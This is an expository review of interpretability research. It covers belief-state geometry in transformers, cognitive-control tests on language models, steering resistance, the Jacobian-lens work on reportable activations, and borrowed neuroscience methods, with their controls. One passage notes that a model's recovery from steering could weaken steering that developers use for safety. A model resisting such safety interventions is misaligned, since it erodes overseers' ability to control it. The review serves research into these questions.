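Suppose a source has the hidden states A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. A reader who knows these numbers but sees only the letters can calculate the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are the reader's belief state, and each new letter changes them by Bayes' rule:

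b′ⱼ ∝ Σᵢ bᵢ P(i → j) P(letter | j)

Here bᵢ is the old probability of state i and b′ⱼ is the new probability of state j.

| Letters so far | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The three numbers always add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle with one hidden state at each corner. Each letter moves the points differently, so the beliefs that follow an A form one smaller, distorted copy of the whole set, and those that follow a B or a C form two others. Each copy contains smaller copies, and after many letters the points can form a fractal. The mathematics comes from computational mechanics, a theory of how to predict a process from its past. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* also uses this theory to reinterpret Conant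 and Ashby's paper.

Shai and colleagues calculated the belief states for a process called Mess3, which also has three hidden states. They recorded the transformer's residual stream at every position for all inputs and looked for a linear map from the final activations to the triangle. The mapped activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. Representing this geometry was also associated with lower prediction error.

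Part of this result is less surprising than it looks, because a transformer has to produce next-letter probabilities anyway, and in the example above those probabilities completely determine the belief state. The probability that the next letter is A is about 0.11 + 0.66 b, where b is the current belief in A. More informative tests use sources for which two belief states give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

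Even so, the experiment found two things the theorems don't require. Wentworth's argument doesn't require a transformer to summarise what it has read, because the earlier tokens remain available, but this transformer's final activations did contain a summary. His theorem also allows any one-to-one code for the probabilities, however scrambled, but here a linear map was enough to recover them.

A linear map is a kind of probe, though, so showing that the transformer uses this geometry would take an intervention like the one on the Othello network. The experiment also tested prediction, not control, since the transformer couldn't influence the source.

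The method is hard to apply to ordinary language models. Shai and colleagues could calculate the correct belief states because they had chosen the process that produced the training data. Nobody knows the hidden states behind internet text, so researchers cannot predict what shape to look for.

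## Do language models have cognitive control?

Cognitive control is the ability to keep to a goal despite habit or distraction. Psychologists usually test it with tasks in which an easy response conflicts with the one the instructions require. Researchers now give these tasks to language models, and some also disturb a model's activations to see whether the model returns to its task.

### The Stroop task

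In the task Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people name the ink colour of words. The word and the ink agree on congruent trials ("red" in red ink) and disagree on incongruent trials ("red" in blue ink). People are slower and make more mistakes on incongruent trials, because reading is more automatic than naming colours.

Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland published a connectionist model in 1990 that explains how an instruction to name the colour of a word's ink can overcome the habit of reading the word. The model has one pathway for reading words and another for naming colours, and the reading pathway is stronger because it has had more practice. Extra units that represent the current task strengthen one pathway and weaken the other. As a simplified example, suppose the word "red" printed in blue ink gives the answer "red" a support of 3 and the answer "blue" a support of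 1. If the instruction to name colours triples the support from the ink and divides the support from the word by six, "blue" wins by 3 to 0.5, though the remaining support for "red" still interferes a little.

Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed conflict monitoring theory in 2001 to explain how people adjust the amount of control. A monitor measures how far incompatible responses are active at the same time, and control increases when this conflict is high, which engineers would call closed-loop control. They measured conflict as energy, as defined for Hopfield's memory network. If two responses inhibit each other with a weight of −1, the energy is the product of their activities. It is 0.25 when both are at 0.5, but 0.09 when one is at 0.9 and the other at 0.1.

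The theory explains an effect called conflict adaptation. People do better on an incongruent trial if the previous trial was also incongruent, supposedly because the extra control from the first trial carries over to the second.

### Conflict tasks in text

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang et al., 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models from 23 families and compared the results with published human data. In its Stroop task, a written colour label replaces the ink, and the model has to give the label and ignore the word. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the distracting word on 37.6% of incongruent trials, so most of their errors came from the distraction and not from random guessing.

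The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters lost about 9 points of accuracy on average, compared with 37 points for all 54 models and 5 for people. But the uncertainty range for the nine runs from about 2 to 19 points, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between model size and interference across the whole set. They tested no closed models.

In the flanker task, the distraction comes from neighbouring symbols. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, told six models to answer "A" if the central letter of a string was X or C, and "L" if it was B or V. In "XXCXX" all the letters correspond to the same answer, but in "BBCBB" the flanking letters correspond to the wrong one. The models were nearly perfect on the first kind of string but scored about 40–60% on the second, where people score about 93–96%. On the second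 kind, a model that always followed the flankers would score 0%, and one that guessed would score 50%. The results could therefore reflect a weak ability to ignore the flankers, or uncertainty about which letter is in the centre, a possibility that de Langis and colleagues raise.

In Hou and colleagues' own flanker task, which used arrows, conflict raised the models' error rate by 12.5 percentage points and people's by 5.9, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But the models' figure includes some that were already guessing on congruent trials and so couldn't get much worse on incongruent ones. Among the 18 models that beat chance on congruent trials, interference exceeded the human figure by about 32 points.

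Cognitive control also includes switching to a new rule. In a card-sorting task in which the correct rule changes without warning, the models that de Langis and colleagues tested were right on 27–44% of trials, compared with 70–80% for people. The models didn't improve as they received more feedback on the new rule.

It isn't clear that such tasks measure a single ability in language models. Hou and colleagues put the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks into a group called cognitive control, and sorted their other tasks into four more groups. They then tested whether a model's scores on all but one of the tasks in a group helped predict its score on the remaining task. The five groups improved predictions slightly, but about 15% of random groupings with the same group sizes did at least as well.

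### What is left without time pressure?

People in these experiments have to answer quickly, and much of the evidence for interference comes from their reaction times. A text version has no equivalent of time pressure or reaction times. It also removes the movement, which matters most in the go/no-go task. In this task, people press a key for one colour and must hold back for another. They press wrongly on about 21% of the trials where they should hold back, because pressing quickly and often makes it hard to stop. A model only has to write "PRESS" or "WITHHOLD", and none of the nine largest models ever wrote "PRESS" when the rule required "WITHHOLD". This shows that they could follow the rule, but they had no prepared movement to stop.

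Text versions of the Stroop task keep only the choice between two sources of information, one of which the model is instructed to ignore. Even that choice differs from the one in the original task, because the colour label is also a word and the model processes both as text. A failure may mean that the model has not identified which word is the label. Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions, and people with unlimited time would probably do better than the published human data suggest.

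Models that accept images can do the Stroop task with real colours. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 of them on Stroop, flanker and related tasks, such as naming an object with the wrong name written across it. Average accuracy fell from 85.2% without conflict to 56.7% with it. As in people, reading was often easier than naming. 35 of the 47 models were clearly better at reporting a word written over a picture of an object than at reporting the object.

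Wang and colleagues compare model size to human thinking time. People answering within about 200 milliseconds mostly guess. With slightly more time, they tend to follow the distraction, so their accuracy on incongruent trials drops below chance. After about 400 milliseconds, they largely overcome it. In tasks with two conflicts at once, small models performed at chance, while larger ones were above chance on congruent trials and below it on incongruent ones. In the ordinary versions of the classic tasks, the larger models did about equally well with and without conflict.

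Wang and colleagues conclude that human-like cognitive control emerges through training and scale, without the special task units of the 1990 model. The larger models' success on the ordinary tasks is reasonable evidence that they can follow an instruction despite a distraction. The drop below chance is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the distraction affects the answer. The same model with more loops, or with room to reason in writing, would also be a closer counterpart to more thinking time than a larger model is. De Langis and colleagues excluded written reasoning because the human tasks leave no time to deliberate.

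### Conflict adaptation in vision-language models

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested whether 13 models adjust their control after meeting a conflict. Each image contained two colour words in coloured type, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. The two words never shared a colour, which rules out a benefit from repetition. In 12 of the models, the correct colour for an incongruent second word (one whose ink didn't match its meaning) had a higher probability if the first word was also incongruent. Qwen2.5 VL 72B showed the opposite pattern, but it made no errors, so the task may have been too easy for it.

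Conflict in the first word helps the model name the second colour, as it does in people, but the cause may be different. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, the answer "blue" is correct only if the task is to name the ink, whereas "red" in red ink gets the same answer whether the task is to name the ink or read the word. After a conflicting word, the model's own answer therefore serves as an example of the right rule. Hu accepts that conflict may help partly by clarifying what the task demands.

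Hu also looked inside one of the models, InternVL 3.5 4B, with transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. In the early layers, more features responded to the word than to the ink colour, and in the late layers the reverse was true. In layers 24 and 25, Hu found a group of features that was more active when both words were incongruent, and removed it by setting the features to zero:

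| First word | Errors on an incongruent second word | After removing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Errors on congruent second words hardly changed, so these features do help the model name the ink color when the word disagrees. It is much less clear whether they produce the adaptation. Removing them widened the gap between the two rows' error rates from 15 percentage points to 38, but lowered the ratio between them from 7 to just under 3. If the features produced the adaptation, removing them should have reduced both the gap and the ratio.

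The features are also active in many unrelated contexts. Without them, the model sometimes just repeated the word "ink", which it had never done before, so the removal may have caused more general damage. Hu doesn't report the effect of removing other, equally active features, which would have been a useful comparison.

### Recovering from steering

Activation steering creates a different kind of conflict, between the user's question and a disturbance inside the model. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model sometimes breaks off an off-topic answer, starts again and gives a better one while the steering continues. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

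Researchers asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, using 38 prompts. They added a vector for an unrelated concept, taken from a sparse autoencoder, to the model's activations at every token of the answer. They set the strength for each concept so that the first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model split each answer into attempts at phrases such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then a recognisable explanation of probability. The score rose from 0 to 75, though the second attempt still included a law of optics.

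Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% of all steered answers the last attempt scored higher than the first. Such improvement occurred in less than 1% of steered answers from the four smaller Llama and Gemma models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The measure misses cases where a model returns to the subject without announcing it. Only one model showed the effect clearly, so McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether it depends on size, design or training.

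They then tried to strengthen and weaken the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. To strengthen it, they added a line to the prompt telling the model to stop and return to the subject whenever it noticed it was drifting. To weaken it, they removed 26 features that had distinguished correctly matched questions and answers from shuffled ones.

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Answers with a restart | Answers that restarted and improved |
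|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| With the self-monitoring prompt | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| With 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |

In every row, about half of the restarts led to a better answer. The prompt made the model restart more often but did not make the restarts more successful. Training a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction had the same effect.

Removing the 26 features cut restarts by about 25%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce the rate of successful recovery, so the effect is specific to these features. But about three quarters of the restarts still occurred without them, so the model can't depend on them entirely.

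### Noticing an error and staying on topic

The model might restart because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or because it reads the off-topic text it has already written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave the openings of steered answers to an unsteered copy of the model as the start of its own answer. The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes restarts less frequent and less likely to succeed.

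The second control concerns what happens after the restart. The new on-topic text could itself keep the model on topic, since a language model tends to continue whatever it has been writing. For 447 episodes of recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text, this time with a simpler relevance score:

- **No prefix:** the model starts its answer from nothing and scores 8.7.
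- **On-topic prefix:** the model continues from an unsteered, relevant passage as long as the real correction, and scores 30.4.
- **Real correction:** the text that the model wrote after its own restart scores 54.5.

The on-topic prefix thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half might come from the specific wording of the correction or from some internal process that the restart triggers. Selection could also explain part of it, because an episode counts as a recovery only if the model improved, so the real corrections were selected for quality and the continuations of the prefix were not.

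McKenzie and colleagues do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit, and the first control shows that a restart doesn't require one. About half of the 26 features are more active on off-topic text and the rest are less active, and removing either kind weakens the effect. Some seem to relate to the structure of a discussion or the repair of mistakes in general. As a group, the features become more active before the model generates the words that signal a restart, but this timing doesn't prove that they cause it. The prompt might have a large effect only because it encourages phrases such as "wait".

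This is still a kind of feedback by the standard used for a thermostat, because the model's off-course output becomes part of its input and changes what it generates next. The experiments establish this loop through the written text, but they do not show whether there is a second loop inside the activations. Either way, the recovery could protect a model from malicious steering, but it could also weaken steering that developers use for safety.

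### Can a model report its own activations?

A model that monitors its own processing should give lower confidence ratings to answers that are likely to be wrong. Hou and colleagues asked models to answer general knowledge questions and rate their confidence, then calculated how often a correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models averaged 0.573 and people averaged 0.714.

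For 41 of the models, Hou and colleagues could also use the probabilities each model gave to the two possible answers. These scored 0.763, compared with 0.569 for the same models' stated confidence. So the probabilities contained information about the models' accuracy that the stated confidence reflected poorly.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activations that a model can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer they calculate

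J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

where h(t) is the activation at that layer for token t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation for the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so it picks out effects that hold across contexts. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every word. Each word therefore has its own direction in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

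In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

This is partly true by construction, because the method selects directions for their effect on words. A better test used concept vectors found by averaging activations instead. The J-space part of each vector accounted for only about 6–7% of its variance, but swapping that part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, scaled to the same size.

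In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the question. They started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and in most trials the model went on to name the right word. When they added no direction, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". So the experiment shows that the model can name an implanted concept, but not that it can tell whether one is present.

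### Can it regulate them?

Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without an instruction, the target almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. People have the same difficulty when they try not to think of a white bear.

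Some of this may come simply from reading the word, since mentioning a concept was sometimes almost as effective as telling the model to focus on it. The arithmetic is more convincing, because neither "nine" nor "seven" appeared in the prompt. The model must have calculated them while copying the sentence.

The result closest to the Stroop task appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the first layers in which the J-space is readable hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but when the model had to name a different one, it failed to avoid "France" about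 five times as often. This is more specific than Hu's result, because the intervention impaired the model's ability to hold back an obvious answer much more than its ability to give one.

### A global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues based their larger interpretation on global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed it into a theory of the brain. The theory holds that many specialised processes work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, where all the other processes can use it. A person can then report the information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

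The J-space has several of these properties. When a model was given a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the passage as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency. It still continued the passage in Spanish, so the replacement changed what the model reported and inferred but not its routine prediction of the next word. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

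Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels with the brain but also list differences. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, a pattern they call ignition. Follow-up tests found something similar with ambiguous inputs, for which the model's later layers settled on one interpretation. The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory, about 25 words compared with the usual three or four items, though many of those words may describe the same idea. A larger difference is that loops between brain areas sustain the human workspace, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers only once for each token, so the model can return to an earlier idea only when it processes the next token.

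Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in another commentary, think the evidence strongly supports a privileged set of representations that the model can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single system. The lens selects every direction for its influence on later words, so the directions may have wide effects only because of how they were selected, and otherwise work independently. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write. And the theory describes a workspace that connects separate modules, but nobody has identified such modules in a language model.

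They also distinguish access to information from subjective experience, and remain very uncertain whether language models have subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. Dehaene and Naccache expect the distinction to disappear once researchers understand how conscious information is processed.

A single workspace with limited room should make it harder to work on one thought while holding another in mind. When the model had to keep a concept in mind during an arithmetic task, its performance got worse, but only moderately.

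## How can a borrowed method be tested?

Neuroscientists developed many of the methods that researchers now apply to artificial networks. It is hard to tell whether such a method gives the right answer about a brain, because nobody knows that answer in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I.

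### Seven ways to study a chip

Engineers explain the 6502 microprocessor as a machine that repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, which could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as three behaviours and looked for anything that would lead a neuroscientist to the engineers' explanation.

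| Analysis | What it found | Why it didn't explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | They perform simple operations, not parts of a game |
| Relating each transistor's activity to screen brightness | A few strongly "tuned" transistors | The examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
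| Correlating transistors | Weak correlations in pairs, strong ones across many | Very simple interactions produced this brain-like pattern |
| Averaging activity by region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were byproducts of the computation |
| Granger causality (does one signal's past help predict another?) | Some real connections between regions | It missed a real connection in Pitfall and reported a doubtful one in Donkey Kong |
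| Reducing all the activity to six signals | Signals that matched the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Knowing that these signals exist doesn't explain how the chip processes information |

The second row shows how a true result can mislead. The researchers forced each transistor on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Suppose Donkey Kong were the only game that needed a certain addition while starting up. A fault in the adder would then stop only Donkey Kong, and the adder would look like a Donkey Kong circuit. Similarly, in an earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist who examines computers damaged by hammer blows could correctly learn that the display needs the video card and still have no idea how a computer works.

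### Was it a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept the objection that brains differ from processors, for example in being noisy and far more parallel. But they see little reason why the same methods should give more meaningful results on brains, and a chip with one type of transistor and no noise ought to be easier to analyse.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes these networks as a better test system than a chip. A test system must not violate the method's assumptions, but it doesn't have to work like a brain. Artificial networks meet this condition more often than a chip does because their units, like neurons, compute weighted sums in parallel and learn their connections. The chip study is therefore weaker evidence about neuroscience. It is also less directly relevant to language models, which resemble Lindsay's test systems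 more than they resemble a 6502.

The experiments were also crude. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) builds on the last point, arguing that the study lacked a prior theory, not data, and that interpretability researchers repeat the mistake with attention maps, probes and activation patching. The criticism fits attention maps and probes better than activation patching, which replaces activations and measures the effect.

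Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, criticize the practice of removing one element at a time. Suppose a system scores 100 if unit A or unit B works and 0 if neither does. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 100, so both look useless. Researchers can instead calculate the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, by adding the units one by one in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. Whichever of A and B is added first contributes 100 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a value of 50.

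Fakhar and Hilgetag tried both single lesions and combinations of lesions on a small network that played Space Invaders. The network played poorly, with an average score of 337 against 148 for random moves. Removing neuron 0 with all its connections had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. Neuron 0 also had the highest Shapley value in the network, so removing combinations revealed an importance that removing the neuron alone had not. Fakhar and Hilgetag did not repeat the chip study, however, and even a perfect ranking of the chip's 3,510 transistors by importance would not show that it contains an adder.

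### Smooth curves from a random walk

Some methods find order where there is none. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and researchers often plot a high-dimensional trajectory along the first two or three. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that a random walk also produces smooth curves in such plots, so a smooth curve alone does not show that the dynamics are orderly.

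In a random walk, each state is the previous state plus a random step:

x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t)

If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, two states m steps apart are then about √m step lengths apart. These distances determine the path's shape, so all such walks have almost the same shape and their PCA plots look the same.

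PCA can work from a table of inner products between the states at different times. For perpendicular steps, the inverse of this table takes second differences, so the position v(t) along a principal component satisfies

2v(t) − v(t−1) − v(t+1) = μv(t)

where the component's variance is proportional to 1/μ. Cosine waves solve this equation. For the kth component of a walk with n steps,

v(t) = cos(πkt/n) and μ = 2(1 − cos(πk/n))

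In a long walk, μ is close to (πk/n)² for the leading components, so their variances fall in proportion to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, which makes the kth component's share of the variance

6/(π²k²)

The first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say that the first two account for about 80%, but their formula gives 76%.) The first component is half a cosine wave and separates the start of the walk from the end. The second is a full wave and separates the middle from both ends. Since cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Someone could easily read this arch as a state that sets out, reaches a turning point and comes back.

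In a random walk of only 32 points, the first two principal components still account for 76% of the variance. A plot of a language model's layer trajectory would therefore show a neat arch even if its 32 layers added unrelated vectors of similar size to the residual stream.

A real attractor can also produce this picture. If the state loses a fraction α of its distance from the origin at each step, its path resembles a free random walk for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, which is about 50 steps when α is 0.01. If the recording is much shorter than that, we can't tell from the curves whether anything is pulling the state back.

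As with the rotations in Llama's residual stream, a random walk is a better control than shuffled time points because it keeps the path's gradual movement. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made this comparison for the weights of an image network, ResNet-50-v2, as it trained. The plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, but the first principal component had more variance than a random walk would produce. This excess variance, unlike the smooth curves, is evidence that the weights drifted in a consistent direction.

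### Rotations in motor cortex

In 2012, Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in monkeys' motor cortex rotates during a reach, although reaching isn't a rhythmic movement. They reduced the activity to six principal components, X, and fitted the rule

dX/dt = MX

where M is skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is minus the entry in the mirrored position. This makes the velocity perpendicular to X, so the state circles the origin. Their method, jPCA, then displays the plane with the strongest rotation. They took the result as evidence that motor cortex acts as a dynamical system, and does not simply represent features of the movement such as its direction.

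In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data from 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They found that the neurons reached their peak activity in roughly the same order in every reach. This shared order is enough to produce a rotation. For example, if one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's a cosine wave, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

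The researchers built a null model by shuffling the kinds of reach separately for each neuron. This removed any coordination specific to one reach but kept the firing order, and the principal components still traced curves. They also simulated neurons that fired one after another, 1 millisecond apart, with random strengths. jPCA found circles when the sequence began at different times in different conditions, but none when all the neurons fired together.

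This objection is weaker than it first appears. By default, jPCA subtracts each neuron's average over all reaches, and after the shuffling it returned only noise. Circles reappeared when Lebedev and colleagues delayed every neuron by 100 milliseconds in half of the conditions. They treat the delay as a technical correction, but it also gives the neurons a shared pattern that differs between conditions, which the shuffling had removed. The simulations show that a firing sequence with varied timing can produce circles, but not that the monkeys' rotations were only the result of such a sequence. A dynamical system might also produce the sequence.

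Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham developed another null model. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* describes how it generates artificial datasets with the same means and correlations across neurons, times and conditions as the real data. If the real data fit a rotation better than nearly all the artificial datasets do, the means and correlations are not enough to explain the rotation.

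*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) reports that motor cortex activity passed this test. The activity no longer passed when the researchers cut the number of neurons to match the smaller number of muscle or movement signals, so a failure with few signals means little. Passing also leaves other explanations open, such as a firing sequence, which is an interaction between neurons and time that the artificial data don't preserve. Under the study's own interpretation, a feedback controller, signals from the moving arm could help produce the rotation.

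Some evidence for internal dynamics doesn't depend on circles. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* (2016) compared whether recordings are simpler to describe across neurons or across conditions. In idealised linear models, responses that follow outside variables are simpler across neurons, and responses that come from internal dynamics are simpler across conditions. Every visual cortex dataset was simpler across neurons, and every motor cortex dataset was simpler across conditions.

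*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) reports that the dynamical and representational accounts still coexist, and proposes a third account based on waves of activity travelling across the cortex. Smoothness and simple correlations don't seem to be enough to explain the rotations, but finding a rotation doesn't identify the mechanism that produces it.

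### Scoring a method against a known answer

Some benchmarks score a model on how well it predicts, not on whether its explanation is right. The Neural Latents Benchmark, which *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) calls a foundational effort, uses real brain recordings. Its co-smoothing score measures how well a model predicts the activity of some neurons from that of others, according to *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026).

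Even a perfect prediction can come from the wrong rule. If a recorded quantity stays at 1, for example, the rules x(t+1) = x(t) and x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5 both predict it perfectly, though the first describes a line attractor and the second a single point attractor.

Researchers can test a method on simulated data by comparing its result with the rule that produced the data. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) started from chaotic systems with 3 or 10 variables, mixed the variables at random into firing rates for 10 or 100 artificial neurons, and drew noisy spikes from those rates. The method then has to recover the original dynamics from the spikes alone. The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extends this approach to systems that perform tasks.

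Recent results for sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation using a few features, show how much the two kinds of score can differ. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder and counted how many of the true directions each found.

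When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. Almost all the features they found were common ones. In this setup, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing nearly all the rare features. When all features were equally common, the best kind found 99.9% of them, while another found 3 out of 3,200.

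Real activations may not consist of sparse random directions, so these percentages don't carry over to language models. But they mean that good reconstruction is not evidence that a method has found the right features.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead used models that couldn't have learned any. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and the randomized models, and had another language model describe each feature the autoencoders found. They scored the descriptions by how well they picked out the words that activate the feature.

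The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The scores were near chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so the measure can detect some differences. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a feature can respond only to "Tuesday" and be easy to describe. That description would be correct even though training did not produce the feature.

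Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. The random versions of the smallest models also scored relatively low, and other researchers using autoencoders found clear differences between trained and random networks that process chess games. But the commonly used scores don't by themselves show that a feature was learned.

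Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models but restricted what the autoencoder could learn by fixing some of its parts at random values or keeping them close to those values. The restricted autoencoders scored nearly as high as normal ones on ease of description (0.87 against 0.90) and detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72).

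One of these controls is only partly random, because it let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start during training. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a turn of 37 degrees can raise a direction's similarity to a useful target to about 0.6. A good score for this control could therefore reflect real learning, which makes the versions with completely fixed parts the cleaner test.

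### Four checks on one claim

Suppose someone claims that a recurrent network adds up the sentiment of a review along a line attractor. Four checks would rule out different mistakes:

| Check | How to apply it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A control that keeps everything except the claimed structure | Compare the network's path with random walks that have the same step sizes | A curve that any gradual movement would produce |
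| A system with a known answer | Analyse one hand-built network that has a line attractor and one that remembers without it | A method that finds line attractors everywhere, or misses real ones |
| An intervention with a predicted effect | Push the state along the line and across it, having predicted that only the first push will last and how far it will shift the answer | A pattern that exists but doesn't do the claimed job |
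| A prediction for a network not yet examined | Train a new network on three categories and predict that its attractor will be a triangle | An explanation that fits only the network it came from |

The right control depends on the claim. A random walk is a suitable control for a claim based on a smooth curve, but testing a claim about learned features requires a network with random weights.

Lindsay points out that a researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and that hand-built systems tend to have the simple mechanisms people already expect. She therefore prefers to test methods on trained networks that nobody yet understands. The third check applies here: an analysis passes if it leads to a hypothesis that survives new experiments.

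The prediction must be specific and made before the experiment. Jonas and Kording's lesions had clear effects, but the lesions did not test a hypothesis about what a transistor did, so almost any result would have been acceptable. The editing scores of Korznikov and colleagues show why an edit should also be compared with one that uses a partly random direction. If both change the model's answer equally well, the edit's success is not evidence that the researcher found the right direction.

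A failure of the fourth check is harder to interpret, because networks trained on the same task can solve it in different ways. If a new network lacks the predicted triangle, the account of the first network may still be correct, but it doesn't generalise to every network trained on the task. To measure how widely it applies, a researcher could predict how many of twenty networks with different starting weights will have the triangle, then train them and count.
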